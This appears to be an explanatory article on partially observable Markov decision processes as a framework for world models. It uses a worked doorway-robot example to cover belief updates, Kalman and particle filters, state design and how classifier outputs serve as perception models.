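# Partially observable decision processes: the formal framework for world models with hidden state, perception, dynamics, reward and forbidden outcomes

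## The parts of the model: state, observation, action, dynamics and reward

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a world whose state it cannot see directly. At each step, the agent picks an action, which may change the state of the world. The agent then receives an observation, which gives partial and often noisy information about the new state, and picks its next action. Engineers have applied the model to robot navigation, machine maintenance and aircraft collision avoidance. It has also become the usual formal description of "world models", systems that predict how an environment will develop. *Compression Forcing* (2026), a paper on video prediction, introduces the POMDP as the common way to formulate them.

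Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, begin with a robot that gets lost in a large office building even though it has a map. Sometimes it tries to move to the next intersection but stays put or overshoots, and sometimes it mistakes a corridor for a corner. A POMDP describes the first kind of error with probabilities for the effects of actions, and the second with separate probabilities for sensor readings. It represents how good or bad an outcome would be separately from both.

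### A robot at a doorway

A much smaller problem can show every part. A robot has to pass through a doorway and cannot see whether a person is behind the door. At the start, the probability that someone is there is 0.3. The robot has two actions, "look" and "cross".

Looking gives a reward of -1 and takes one time step. During that step, a person in the doorway leaves with probability 0.2, and if nobody is there, someone arrives with probability 0.1. At the end of the step, the robot's sensor reports "motion" with probability 0.8 if someone is there and 0.1 if not. Crossing takes effect immediately and ends the episode. The robot receives a reward of 10 if the doorway is empty and has a collision if it is not.

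The world can change while the robot looks. After one look, but before the robot reads the sensor, the probability that someone is there has gone from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because almost every action does both. For example, their robot learns that a corridor was a dead end by driving into the wall.

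The collision has not yet been assigned a reward. A designer can give it a large negative reward or treat it as a forbidden outcome, whose probability the robot must keep below a stated limit regardless of the reward it would bring. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, allows for this second option by listing a safety cost alongside the reward.

### When the agent sees the state

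Suppose first that the door is made of glass. The robot can then see at every step whether someone is there, so its problem becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), the simpler model that the POMDP extends. An MDP has four parts. S is the set of states, here "present" and "absent". A is the set of actions. The dynamics, T(s'|s,a), give the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. For example, T(absent | present, look) = 0.2. The reward, R(s,a), is the expected immediate payoff from taking action a in state s. Here it is −1 for looking in either state and +10 for crossing an empty doorway.

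The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about the dynamics. Given the present state and the present action, everything earlier is irrelevant to what happens next:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The same holds for the expected reward. Whether the assumption is true depends largely on what the modeller includes in the state. In the doorway problem, a person leaves with probability 0.2 at every step, however long they have been there. If visitors always stayed for exactly five steps, "present" would no longer be an adequate state, because the chance of leaving would depend on when the person arrived. The modeller could fix this by splitting "present" into five states, one for each step of the visit. "State" in this framework means everything about the present that affects the future, so a modeller often needs a longer list of states to capture it all.

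The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Discounting makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret γ as the probability that the run continues after each step, in which case the expected discounted sum equals the expected total of undiscounted rewards. For example, a discount factor of 0.99 suits a robot that has a 1% chance of being switched off after each step.

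A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can be a lookup table from states to actions, because the agent sees the current state and knowing earlier states would not help it choose better. When the process has no fixed end, one such table is optimal from every starting state, a result that Kaelbling and colleagues credit to Howard. When the number of steps is fixed, the best action can also depend on how many remain.

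For the robot at the glass door, the table has two rows: cross if the doorway is empty, and look again if it is not. Without discounting, this is the best policy as long as the reward for a collision is below 5, which is the expected total reward from waiting when someone is in the doorway. The person takes five steps to leave on average, each with a reward of −1, and the robot then receives 10 for crossing. Averaged over the starting probabilities, the robot's expected total reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. A robot behind a solid door cannot expect more than this, since it has the same actions and less information.

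### When the state is hidden

If the door is solid, S, A, T and R stay the same, but the model also needs O, the set of possible observations, and an observation model, Z(o|s), the probability of observing o in state s. The POMDP is then the tuple (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ), together with the probabilities of the starting state.

| Part | Symbol | In the doorway problem |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | present, absent |
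| Starting probabilities | b₀ | present 0.3, absent 0.7 |
| Actions | A | look, cross |
| Observations | O | motion, no motion |
| Dynamics of "look" | T | a present person leaves with probability 0.2; an absent one arrives with probability 0.1 |
| Observation model | Z | "motion" with probability 0.8 if present, 0.1 if absent |
| Reward | R | −1 for looking; +10 for crossing an empty doorway; a collision otherwise |

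The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Partially Observable Decision Processes*, describes a POMDP as an MDP combined with a hidden Markov model, which is a process whose hidden state changes and produces observations without any agent acting on it. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state.

Definitions vary slightly between authors. Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation depend on both the action and the resulting state, which makes sense for a robot that can point its camera in different directions. The shorter form Z(o|s) is enough for the doorway example, where only looking produces a report. In other problems, the modeller can include the last action in the state and still use the shorter form, though this again increases the number of states.

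The larger change is to the policy. An agent that does not know the state cannot use a table from states to actions. A table from the latest observation to an action works poorly because, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, their office robot would do the same thing at every spot that looks the same. Choosing actions partly at random helps, since a deterministic table tends to trap the robot in loops, but the agent needs a memory to act really well.

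The doorway problem shows how much that memory can matter. Suppose two robots have each looked twice, and both read "no motion" on the second look. The first robot also read "no motion" on its first look, so its probability that someone is behind the door is 0.04. The second robot read "motion" on its first look, so its probability is 0.29, almost what it was before either look. A policy that uses only the latest report has to send both robots through the door or neither.

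So the policy has to take in the history, the whole sequence of actions and observations so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy this way, as a mapping from the history to a probability distribution over actions. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Ten looks can produce 1,024 sequences of reports and twenty looks more than a million, and a policy that lists a response to each grows at the same rate. The classical remedy is for the agent to summarize its history as a belief, a probability distribution over the states. This summary loses nothing that matters for the decision if the agent computes it correctly from a correct model.

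Zhu adds that history can be useful even when the state is fully observable. A robot at a glass door that doesn't know how often people leave can estimate the 0.2 only by remembering past comings and goings. The hidden quantity is then part of the dynamics. Kaelbling and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the planner starts with a complete and correct model of the dynamics and rewards. Much of the work on world models since then has been about learning such a model from data.

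### Where the framework came from

The mathematics comes from control theory. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, described the general problem for a discrete set of states. Operations researchers, who study decisions in industry and logistics, took it up and gave it its present name. Three decades later, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman brought it into artificial intelligence with *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, which presented it as a formal basis for planning problems that AI researchers already cared about and reported that the existing algorithms were highly inefficient. As of 2026, researchers still cite their longer 1998 paper for the definition.

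The idea of a world model has a separate and older source in psychology. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose, as an engineer tests a bridge on paper instead of sending a train over it. For Craik, such a model had to work like the thing it models but did not have to look like it. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the same way as the tide does. He also warned that any working model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object.

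In a POMDP, T is close to Craik's model of external reality that includes the agent's own actions, and a planner uses T to try out alternatives, as he proposed. His remark about appearance is also relevant, because much of the current debate about world models concerns systems that are most striking for how good their output looks.

### What counts as a world model

By 2026 the term "world model" covered so many kinds of system that *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reported that it had no universally accepted definition. Several groups proposed definitions, most of which started from the loop of action, state and observation.

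World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) classifies world models by which part of the loop they output. Renderers output observations, usually video frames for human viewers, and are judged by visual fidelity. A renderer may produce a flawless aerial shot of a city whose streets turn out to be incoherent when a viewer tries to drive through them. Simulators output state, meaning geometry and physics that hold up under inspection and that other programs can compute with. Planners take an observation and a goal and output actions. The essay counts vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, among the attempts at planners.

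World Labs sells such models, so it has a commercial interest in the essay's claims. The essay calls the simulator the most consequential of the three and then presents the company's own product, Marble, as a first step into simulation. Marble generates 3D scenes that a viewer can explore, along with collision meshes for a physics engine. In POMDP terms, such a scene describes a state. The physics engine supplies the dynamics, which determine what happens to the scene when somebody pushes the cup off the table.

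The sharpest criticism of the taxonomy came the following month in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The team grants that the three categories clear up some confusion, but objects that they classify a model's outputs and leave the internal model undefined. The same internal model could produce pixels, state vectors or proposed actions, depending on what a user asks for. For example, the team finds that NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 works as a renderer, a simulator or a planner in different modes, on one shared architecture. The team defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources. It would also sort systems along a second axis, by whether they predict directly in pixels, in compact learned variables (a latent state) or in explicit 3D structure.

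World Labs had already conceded part of this objection in its essay, which describes the categories as "three projections of a single underlying understanding" and predicts that they will merge. The objection still limits the taxonomy's usefulness, because two systems that both output video get the same label even if one maintains a persistent scene behind the frames and the other extends a pattern of pixels. That difference determines whether a robot could rely on either system.

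The Shanghai team also maps the three roles onto the formal parts, with the simulator approximating the transition model T, the renderer approximating the observation model Z, and the planner weighing possible futures and choosing an action. The match is loosest for renderers, because Z(o|s) starts from a state and many video models have no explicit state. They predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions, which *Compression Forcing* gives as the primary objective of a world model. At the doorway, such a model could learn from recorded runs the exact probability that a first look returns "motion", which is 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.1 = 0.317. But the robot's decision depends on the probability that someone is behind the door, which a log of sensor reports doesn't record.

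Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenWorldLib* that researchers typically define a world model by three conditional distributions: the next state given the present state and action (T), the observation given the state (Z), and the reward given the state and action (R). They argue that this definition alone is too broad, and also require the model to build its representations from perception, simulate the effects of actions and have a long-term memory. They exclude text-to-video generation because it takes in no complex perceptual input, and code generation and web search because they have little to do with the physical world.

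*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines world models differently. It includes models of websites and software, which it treats as worlds with their own laws. It leaves out the reward, the discount factor and the policy, which it describes as using the model's predictions. Keeping the reward separate is useful in practice. If the robot's owner decides that speed matters more, R changes but the behaviour of the people behind the door does not, so a world model that excludes the reward needs no retraining.

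Chu and colleagues also require a simulator to do more than output state. Its predictions must stay usable over many steps, respect the laws of the domain, and change in a stable and sensible way when the action changes. It is easy to miss when a model fails the last requirement. A model trained on footage of the doorway might produce believable visitors but predict the same future whether the robot waits or drives forward, which makes it useless for choosing between the two.

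Sources disagree about whether a planner is a world model. World Labs says it is. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of models for robots, excludes a vision-language-action model that merely reacts to what it sees, because it classes a system with no identifiable mechanism for prediction as a policy. This exclusion fits the POMDP better, since a policy is a rule for acting on the history and need not contain T or Z in any recognisable form. Zhu uses the broadest definition, which includes any learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Under so broad a definition, buyers and readers can infer very little from the name alone and have to find out which of T, Z and R a given system supplies.

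## Belief: keeping track of a state that cannot be seen

A belief gives each possible hidden state a probability, based on everything the agent has done and observed so far. The doorway problem has only two states, so the robot's belief is a single number, b, the probability that someone is behind the door, which starts at 0.30. Each time the robot looks, it calculates a new belief from the old one and what it saw, a process engineers call filtering.

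### Predict, then reweight

The calculation has two steps. The first allows for changes in the world since the last report. For each possible next state s', the robot adds up the probabilities of all the ways of getting there:

b⁻(s') = Σₛ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

During a look, a person who is present stays with probability 0.8, and if no one is present, someone arrives with probability 0.1. So b⁻ = 0.8b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.7b. For b = 0.30, this gives 0.31, as found earlier.

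The second step brings in the sensor report by Bayes' rule. The robot multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of the report in that state, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

b'(s') = Z(o|s') b⁻(s') / Σₓ Z(o|x) b⁻(x)

The sum in the denominator runs over all states x and equals the probability of getting that report. Suppose the first look is quiet, meaning the sensor reports "no motion". The numerator is 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.062 for "present" and 0.69 × 0.9 = 0.621 for "absent". These add up to 0.683, so the new belief in "present" is 0.062 / 0.683, or about 0.091. If the sensor reports "motion" instead, the new belief in "present" is 0.248 / 0.317, or about 0.78.

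The same step is quicker to compute using odds. Motion is eight times as likely when a person is there as when no one is, so detecting it multiplies the odds of "present" by 8. Detecting no motion multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22.

If the robot keeps looking and every look is quiet, its belief goes like this:

| Quiet look | Belief after predicting | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|
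| 1st | 0.310 | 0.091 |
| 2nd | 0.164 | 0.042 |
| 3rd | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| 4th | 0.122 | 0.030 |

The first look cuts the risk by more than two thirds, and the fourth hardly changes it. Combined, the two steps turn b into (0.02 + 0.14b) / (0.83 − 0.49b) after a quiet look. The belief stops changing when this equals b, or 0.49b² − 0.69b + 0.02 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.0296. A higher belief before a quiet look always leads to a higher belief after it, so a belief that starts above 0.0296 keeps approaching that value but never falls below it.

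The probability has a floor because someone may arrive between looks. If nobody ever came or went, ten quiet looks would bring it down to about one in eight million, even with this mediocre sensor. With arrivals, the probability after the prediction step is never below 0.1. Even a robot that was certain the doorway was empty would be at 0.024 after one more quiet look, and so less sure than before. To bring the risk of collision below 1%, the robot needs a better sensor or a shorter gap between looks, because taking more looks with the same sensor and gap would not be enough.

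Old evidence also becomes less informative over time. If the sensor stops reporting after the third quiet look, only the prediction step updates the belief, which rises from 0.032 to 0.12, 0.19 and 0.23 over the next three steps. It eventually settles at one third, the long-run fraction of time that someone is behind the door.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with more states, in which an agent learns from not seeing the goal. Four cells lie in a row from west to east. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent moves in the direction it intends with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, staying in place if it hits an end wall. At first it is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells. It tries to move east twice and does not see the goal either time. Its belief that it is in the easternmost cell rises from 0.33 to 0.45 and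 then to 0.74, because if it had started in either of the other cells, it would probably have reached the goal by now.

### Why the belief can replace the history

The previous section stated without proof that a belief loses nothing that matters for the decision. To see why this is true, we can imagine two robots with the same correct model that reached the same belief b through different histories.

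1. Both expect the same immediate reward from any action a, namely Σₛ b(s) R(s,a).
2. Both give the same probability to each report that might follow. The prediction b⁻ depends only on b and a, and the probability of report o is Σₛ' Z(o|s') b⁻(s').
3. If both take the same action and get the same report, they again have the same belief, since the update uses only b, a and o.
4. With one step left, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, which by step 1 is the same for both robots. With two steps left, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the belief that follows, averaged over the possible reports. By steps 1 to 3, that is also the same for both. The argument then repeats for three steps left, four, and so on.

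As a formula, with Vₖ(b) for the best expected total over the last k steps and b' for the belief after report o:

Vₖ₊₁(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σₒ P(o|b,a) Vₖ(b') ]

The history enters the right-hand side only through b. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. An agent that keeps its belief up to date can therefore delete its log of actions and reports. For a process that never ends, a discount factor below 1 makes distant rewards count for so little that a long enough finite horizon approximates the infinite one as closely as anyone likes.

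*Problems with Partial Information*, a chapter of lecture notes on control, sets out the proof's easily overlooked assumptions. Given the present state, the sensor's errors must be independent of everything that happened earlier, including its own past errors. The agent must also choose its action from the history alone. This second assumption fails if a human operator who can see the doorway through a window sometimes presses "cross" on the robot's behalf. The press is then evidence that the doorway is empty, but the update formula does not include that evidence.

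The same notes warn that a belief is not always smaller than the history it replaces. At the doorway, one number replaces a list that grows with every look. But if the hidden state is a position along a corridor, the history is a finite list of readings, while the belief is a whole curve over positions, which may take infinitely many numbers to describe. The belief saves memory only when that curve has a simple form. (Predictive state representations avoid hidden states altogether and summarize the history by the probabilities of future observations.)

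Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent needs to know how uncertain it is, for example to decide whether to stop and ask for directions. They therefore reject a simpler summary, the single most likely state, as a general solution. In the doorway example, the most likely state is "absent" both before the first look and after the fourth, but the risk of a collision is ten times higher before the first look.

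### The belief as a new kind of state

The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the report, so beliefs have the Markov property. The agent also always knows its own belief. A planner can therefore treat the problem as an ordinary MDP, called the "belief MDP", whose states are beliefs. It has the same actions as the original problem, and its dynamics come from the belief update. For example, from a belief of 0.30, looking leads to 0.78 with probability 0.317 and to 0.091 with probability 0.683. Weighted by their probabilities, these two beliefs average 0.31, the same as the prediction. A look can move the belief far from the predicted value in either direction, but the expected change from that value is zero.

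The reward in the belief MDP is the expected reward Σₛ b(s) R(s,a). Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a belief computed from a correct model matches the true probabilities, so the expected reward is real. If the model is incorrect, the expected reward can be wrong too. Suppose the sensor misses half the people present, while the robot's model assumes it misses one in five. After one quiet look, the robot calculates a risk of 0.091 when the true risk is 0.20, so it will cross too readily and collide more than twice as often as it expects. The accuracy of the belief therefore depends on Z, which a modeller has to get from tests of the sensor or from a trained perception model.

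The belief MDP has a continuous state space even when the original problem has only two states, because b can be any number between 0 and 1. With three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle, and with n states they fill a space of n − 1 dimensions. From a fixed starting belief, the robot can reach only finitely many others in a given number of looks, but more looks make more beliefs reachable, and the robot could start from any belief. A lookup table like the one that solved the glass-door problem would therefore need infinitely many rows. Planning algorithms avoid needing such a table by using regularities in how the value changes with the belief.

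### The Kalman filter

Computing the belief can be too much work even before any planning. With n states, the prediction step sums n terms for each of n next states, so a map with 10,000 locations needs 100 million multiplications per step. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller call the full belief intractable for large problems, but say that an approximate belief can often stay fairly close to the true one. When the state is continuous, the sums become integrals, which have exact solutions only in a few special cases (Doucet, Godsill and Andrieu, 2000).

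The most important of these is the one that *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) made famous. The Kalman filter assumes that the next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus random noise, that the observation is a linear function of the state plus more noise, and that all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with known variance. If the starting belief is also Gaussian, every later belief is too. A Gaussian is fixed by its mean and variance, so the filter only has to update those.

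For a robot driving down a corridor, let m be its estimated position and p the variance of that estimate. It drives a distance a with wheels that add variance q, and then takes a reading o from a sensor with variance v:

m⁻ = m + a, p⁻ = p + q

k = p⁻ / (p⁻ + v), m' = m⁻ + k(o − m⁻), p' = (1 − k)p⁻

Say the robot's estimated position is 2.0 metres, with a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 centimetres). It drives one metre, which adds 0.05 to the variance, so the prediction is 3.0 metres with a variance of 0.09. The sensor reads 3.5 metres and also has a variance of 0.09. The prediction and the reading are equally reliable, so k is 0.5 and the new estimate is halfway between them, at 3.25 metres, with a standard deviation of 21 centimetres.

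The formula for the variance does not include the reading. If the sensor glitches and reads 30 metres, the estimate jumps to 16.5 metres but the uncertainty stays at 21 centimetres. Under the filter's assumptions such a reading practically never occurs, so the formulas do not discount it. Engineers using the filter on real sensors usually add a separate test to reject absurd readings.

A single Gaussian, or bell curve, also cannot represent two separate possibilities. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If the two are equally likely, the Gaussian with the right mean and variance peaks at floor five and a half, between the two places where the robot might be.

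When the equations are not linear, the usual fix is the extended Kalman filter, which replaces them with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, tested it on a deliberately difficult problem. The state was a single number x that moved nonlinearly, and the sensor measured x²/20 plus noise, so a reading gave no direct information about the sign of x. Over 50 steps, the filter's 95% region contained the true state only about 30% of the time, which means the filter greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

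### The particle filter

Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative, the bootstrap filter, which is now the standard form of the particle filter. It represents the belief as a large set of guesses about the state, called particles, and updates them in three stages. It first moves each particle by drawing a next state at random from the dynamics. It then weights each particle by the probability of the actual observation in that new state. Finally, it draws a new set of particles at random in proportion to the weights. This last stage, called resampling, tends to copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights.

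At the doorway, 1,000 particles would start as roughly 300 "present" and 700 "absent". Moving them changes the counts to about 310 and 690. After a quiet look, each "present" particle has weight 0.2 and each "absent" one 0.9, so the "present" particles have a combined weight of 62 out of 683. Resampling leaves about 91 "present" particles out of 1,000, which matches the exact belief of 0.091 apart from random variation.

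The method needs only a way to simulate the dynamics and a formula for Z, and it can represent a belief with any number of peaks. On the x²/20 problem, Gordon and colleagues found that 500 particles kept the estimate very close to the true state most of the time, though the true state fell just outside the 95% region at a couple of steps. At step 21 the particles formed two clusters, with the true state near the larger one, while the extended Kalman filter had put its single bell curve somewhere else.

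The main weakness is that most particles can end up with almost no weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. As *A critical analysis of resampling strategies for the regularized particle filter* (2017) explains, it equals the number of particles when all have the same weight and 1 when a single particle has all of it. With 1,000 particles at the doorway, the effective sample size is about 820 after a quiet look and about 490 after a report of motion, because motion favours the smaller group. Resampling restores equal weights but fills the set with copies. Gordon and colleagues warn that if the dynamics contain no randomness to spread the copies out, all the particles may soon share a single value.

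Large states make this much worse. *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited* (Bengtsson, Bickel and Li, 2008) simulated a single update with 10, 50 and 100 independent Gaussian variables, each with its own noisy reading. Even though the number of particles rose from 316 to 100,000 as the dimension grew, the largest weight moved towards 1, so that a single particle increasingly represented the whole belief. The paper proved that this collapse happens whenever the number of particles grows more slowly than exponentially in the cube root of the dimension. It also argued, without giving the full proof, that in the Gaussian case the number must grow at least exponentially in the dimension itself. Noise with heavier tails slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) estimates that 200 such variables need at least 10¹¹ particles.

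These results contradict Gordon and colleagues' early expectation that the number of particles should not have to rise with the dimension if the parts of the state were independent. It does have to rise, because each particle is a guess about all the parts at once, and its weight is the product of how well it does on each. *Generative Model Proposal based Particle Filtering for Data Assimilation* (Nagda, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theory in the rule that the number of particles has to be at least about exp(τ²/2), where τ² is the variance of the log-likelihood across the particles. For a system that watches many doorways like the robot's, each with its own sensor, τ² is about 0.62 per door. The rule then gives roughly 6 million particles for 50 doors and 35 trillion for 100. The filter needs this many because it treats the doors as one large state, but if the doors are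 independent, 100 separate beliefs of one number each do the same job exactly.

Weather forecasters face a milder version of this problem because the weather in two distant places is only loosely connected. Nagda and colleagues describe localized particle filters, which weight and resample each region separately. They also describe the ensemble Kalman filter, which is common in operational forecasting. It moves its samples through the full nonlinear dynamics, then updates them as if the belief were Gaussian. It scales to very large systems but, like the Kalman filter, handles beliefs with several peaks poorly.

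The paper's own method uses a trained generative network to move each particle towards states that fit the new observation before weighting it. The weights then correct for errors in the network, as long as T and Z are right. In tests on simulated chaotic systems, the method was more accurate than the classical filters, with the largest gains where the observations were far from Gaussian. But even the best possible way of moving the particles still requires very large numbers of them in high dimensions, so the paper also adds a localized version. Another recent survey, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), still lists collapse over long horizons and in large systems as the main difficulty with particle filters.

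### What has to go into the state

Everything so far assumes that the state has the Markov property. A modeller can leave out a fact about the world, such as the colour of a visitor's coat, only if it doesn't affect later states, observations or rewards. In a second test, Gordon and colleagues tracked a moving target, whose next position depends on its velocity as well as its present position. So they used a state of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, although the sensor measured only the direction to the target.

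A variable missing from the model can do harm without any obvious sign. Suppose one sensor in a hundred is dead and always reports "no motion". The robot's errors are then correlated across looks, because a dead sensor misses a person every time. The two-state model still treats each quiet look as independent evidence, and its belief settles at 0.030 no matter how many quiet looks follow.

The fix is to include the sensor's condition in the state, which gives four states: present or absent, each with a working or a dead sensor. The update rule stays the same, but the probability that someone is there now falls to 0.038 after four quiet looks and then rises to 0.056 after ten and 0.16 after twenty. Even when the doorway is empty, a working sensor gives a false alarm one time in ten, so it would stay quiet for twenty looks in a row only about 1.4% of the time. After twenty quiet looks, the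 robot should put the chance of a dead sensor at 43%.

With the extra variable, someone has to supply the failure rate, and the belief takes three numbers instead of one. Every further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Twenty of them make about a million states, and a full table of T for a single action would have about a trillion entries. At the extreme, the modeller could use the entire history as the state. *Problems with Partial Information* shows that this always works in principle, but no history occurs twice in the same run, so the agent could never learn from experience what usually follows it.

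Approximate filters can also lose a variable that the model includes. With 50 particles and a failure rate of 1%, there is a 60% chance that no particle starts with a dead sensor. In that case no particle can acquire one later, because a working sensor never dies in this model, and the robot will treat the silence as good news however long it looks.

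## Perception models: turning sensor data into evidence about the state

So far the robot's sensor has had two possible reports, so four numbers were enough to specify Z(o|s). Suppose the owner now fits a frosted window in the door and gives the robot a camera, so that each observation is an image. Even at 64 by 64 pixels, the number of possible colour images has almost 30,000 digits. A complete Z would need a probability for each of them, both with someone behind the glass and without. Those probabilities depend on what people wear, how they stand, the light in the corridor and the dirt on the lens. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) treat the space of images as effectively unbounded and this part of Z as unknown.

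The reverse question, whether a given image shows someone behind the door, has only two answers. Engineers collect images, label each with the true state, and train a classifier to output f(s|o), an estimate of the probability of state s given image o. The classifier only has to learn whether a red blur means a person, not how common red coats are. Unlike encoders trained without state labels, this kind of perception model needs people to name the states and label examples of them.

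### Converting the classifier's output

The belief update needs Z(o|s), and the classifier estimates P(s|o). Bayes' rule connects them:

Z(o|s) = P(s|o) P(o) / P(s)

The probabilities on the right all refer to the data the classifier learned from. There P(s) is simply the share of images that show state s, written d(s) below. Nobody knows P(o), the probability of this exact image, but it is the same for every state, so it cancels when the update divides by the total. What remains is:

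b'(s') = [f(s'|o) / d(s')] b⁻(s') / Σₓ [f(x|o) / d(x)] b⁻(x)

A classifier's output combines evidence from the image with how common each state was in training. The robot already has a prediction b⁻ of how likely each state is. Dividing the output by d(s), the frequency of state s in training, removes the training frequencies so that the robot doesn't count them as evidence from the image.

Suppose the camera produces only two kinds of image, quiet and motion, with the same probabilities as the old sensor. The classifier comes from another building, where people were present in 10% of the images, and its probabilities are exactly correct for those images. For a quiet image, it gives "present" a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.024.

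After the prediction step, the robot's belief is 0.31. If an engineer uses 0.024 and 0.976 in place of Z in the update, the belief after one quiet look is about 0.011, when it should be 0.091. Dividing by the training frequencies first gives 0.024 / 0.1 = 0.24 and 0.976 / 0.9 = 1.08. Their ratio is 0.22, the same as 0.2 / 0.9 for the old sensor, so the update gives the correct belief.

Leaving out the division multiplies the odds of "present" by an extra 1/9 at every look. A motion image should multiply the odds by 8 but instead multiplies them by 8/9, so the belief in "present" falls from 31% to 29% even though the camera detected motion. Testing the classifier on images from the first building would not reveal the problem, because its probabilities are correct there.

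In machine learning, this correction is called adjusting for prior shift or label shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained before a disease outbreak, whose results should change once the disease becomes more common. Outside a POMDP, the new frequencies have to be estimated separately. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) does this during use and reweights the classifier's output to match. A robot that tracks a belief doesn't need this extra step, because b⁻ is its current estimate of how likely each state is.

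If the training set contains equally many images of each state, d(s) cancels as well, and the update can use the raw output directly. With a large pretrained model, nobody knows d(s). In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) use a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. They ask it, for example, whether the top shelf is clear, and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". They then adjust these probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds on a set of labelled images. The intercept tends to pull the output towards the frequencies in that set, which an engineer can count and divide by.

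Another approach treats the classifier's output as the observation. The original doorway sensor can be treated this way, with "motion" as a detector's output and 0.8 and 0.1 as measured rates. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, define Z(o|s) as the probability that perception outputs o in state s, and estimate it from labelled data as intervals. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) also describes only the errors of a car's perception, such as missed objects and noise, not the process that produces them. Rates measured separately for each state need no division by d(s). But if the output is just a label, a low-confidence "absent" counts as much as a high-confidence one.

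### Perception-Based Beliefs

Schäfers and colleagues built a full planning system, Perception-Based Beliefs, around a classifier. They assume that the dynamics, the rewards and the behaviour of any simple sensors are known, so only the image part of Z is missing. In their running example, a car at a junction should cross only if the traffic light is green and no ambulance is coming. The car has a camera for the light and a microphone for the siren.

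The framework splits the state into the variables that affect the images, sᵥ, and the rest. It splits the observation into images, oᵥ, and other readings, oᵣ. It then assumes that Z factorises:

Z(o|s) = Zᵥ(oᵥ|sᵥ) Zᵣ(oᵣ|s)

At the junction, sᵥ is the colour of the light. The assumption is false if the background of the photograph also reveals where the car is. In that case the system simply ignores the extra clue, and its policy still works but may not be the best available. With the classifier in place of Zᵥ, the update becomes:

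b'(s') ∝ f(s'ᵥ|oᵥ) Zᵣ(oᵣ|s') b⁻(s')

The formula has no d(s) because Schäfers and colleagues choose a uniform prior over the image variables. Using that prior, they prove that the result equals the standard belief update if the classifier is exact, meaning f(sᵥ|oᵥ) = P(sᵥ|oᵥ). The classifier from the other building is exact for its own data, and this formula would give the robot a belief of 1.1%. The paper also defends the formula as the product of two opinions, one from the prediction and one from the image. But that argument requires the second opinion to come from the image alone, and when the training set is unbalanced, the opinion also depends on how often each state appears in it.

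Planning also requires simulating future observations, but Zᵥ is unknown and so can't be sampled. The system instead draws photographs from a labelled set that it keeps separate from the classifier's training data. It runs each photograph through the classifier and updates the belief with the output, so the policy accounts for the classifier's mistakes. If it read the state from the labels instead, planning would never include ambiguous images. The final test uses a third set of photographs.

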